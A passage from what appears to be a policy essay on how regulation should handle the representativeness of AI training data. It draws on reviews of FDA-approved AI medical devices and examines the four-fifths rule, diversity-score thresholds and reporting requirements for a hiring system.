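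Public information about FDA-approved AI medical devices falls far short of these standards. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's public documents on 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% did not report their ages. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of these summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic information and 53.3% did not give the size of the training sample.

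The two reviews must have counted differently, since about 18% of the documents in the first gave ages, while fewer than 5% in the second had any demographic information. Both rely on public summaries, and manufacturers may have given the FDA more detail in private. The reviews therefore show that a hospital choosing a device usually can't find out whether its training data were representative, but not that the data were unrepresentative. Both cover devices from before the 2025 draft, so they can't show whether it has helped.

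Medical researchers also disagree about what representativeness means. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) divides it into the variety of people and data sources, the amount and detail of the data, and the balance between labels. None of these involves comparing the dataset with the patients who will use the product. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), however, defines representativeness entirely by comparison with reference data.

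### Should the rules set numbers?

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that people can check them. Article 10 currently lets the hiring company choose recent applicants as its reference population and report a perfect score, so a regulator would have to dispute whether the data are "sufficiently" representative. With a common reference population and a minimum count, buyers could compare products and small companies would know what they have to do. The medical reviews suggest that developers publish little when nobody requires them to.

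Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US federal hiring guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is easy to apply but unreliable for small groups. If hiring software shortlists 10% of other applicants and three of 30 older women, the ratio is 1. If it shortlists two of the women, the ratio falls to 0.67, below the threshold, so one person decides the result. This weakness matters because small groups are also most at risk from gaps in training data.

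The effect of a legal minimum for a diversity score would also depend on the formula used. *Metric Hub* (2026), which tests quality measures on medical data, describes a dataset that researchers deliberately unbalanced by sex. Its Hill number, the effective number of groups, fell from almost 2 to 1.47. At 1.47, the rarer sex makes up 13% of the data if the Hill number is of order 1, and 20% if it is of order 2. A legal minimum of 1.5 would therefore allow more imbalance under order 1 than under order 2.

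Meeting one threshold can also make a dataset fail another. In the same data, changing the balance of recording devices also changed the balance of labels and the variety of ages. A developer who had to meet separate minimums for devices, labels and ages might have to discard good data.

The medical-image experiments provide a stronger objection. The mix of men and women mattered for Alloula and colleagues' skin-lesion models but hardly at all for their chest X-ray models, so a single minimum share for women would be too low for the first or too high for the second. Such a rule could also lead developers to spend their budget on the groups it names and neglect scanners or clinics, which often mattered more.

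Fixed numerical limits are easier to justify when they apply to a system's errors, because errors are what harm people. The standard should also specify the test conditions, since a police force can meet a limit on false alerts from live face recognition just by shortening its watchlist.

Rules could also specify what developers must report and let each field set the acceptable values. For the hiring system, the company would have to report its reference population, the number of applicants and successful applicants in each group and combination of groups, and the error rates with their margins of uncertainty. A buyer would then learn that the training data included only two successful older women, which neither a diversity score nor the phrase "sufficiently representative" would reveal.
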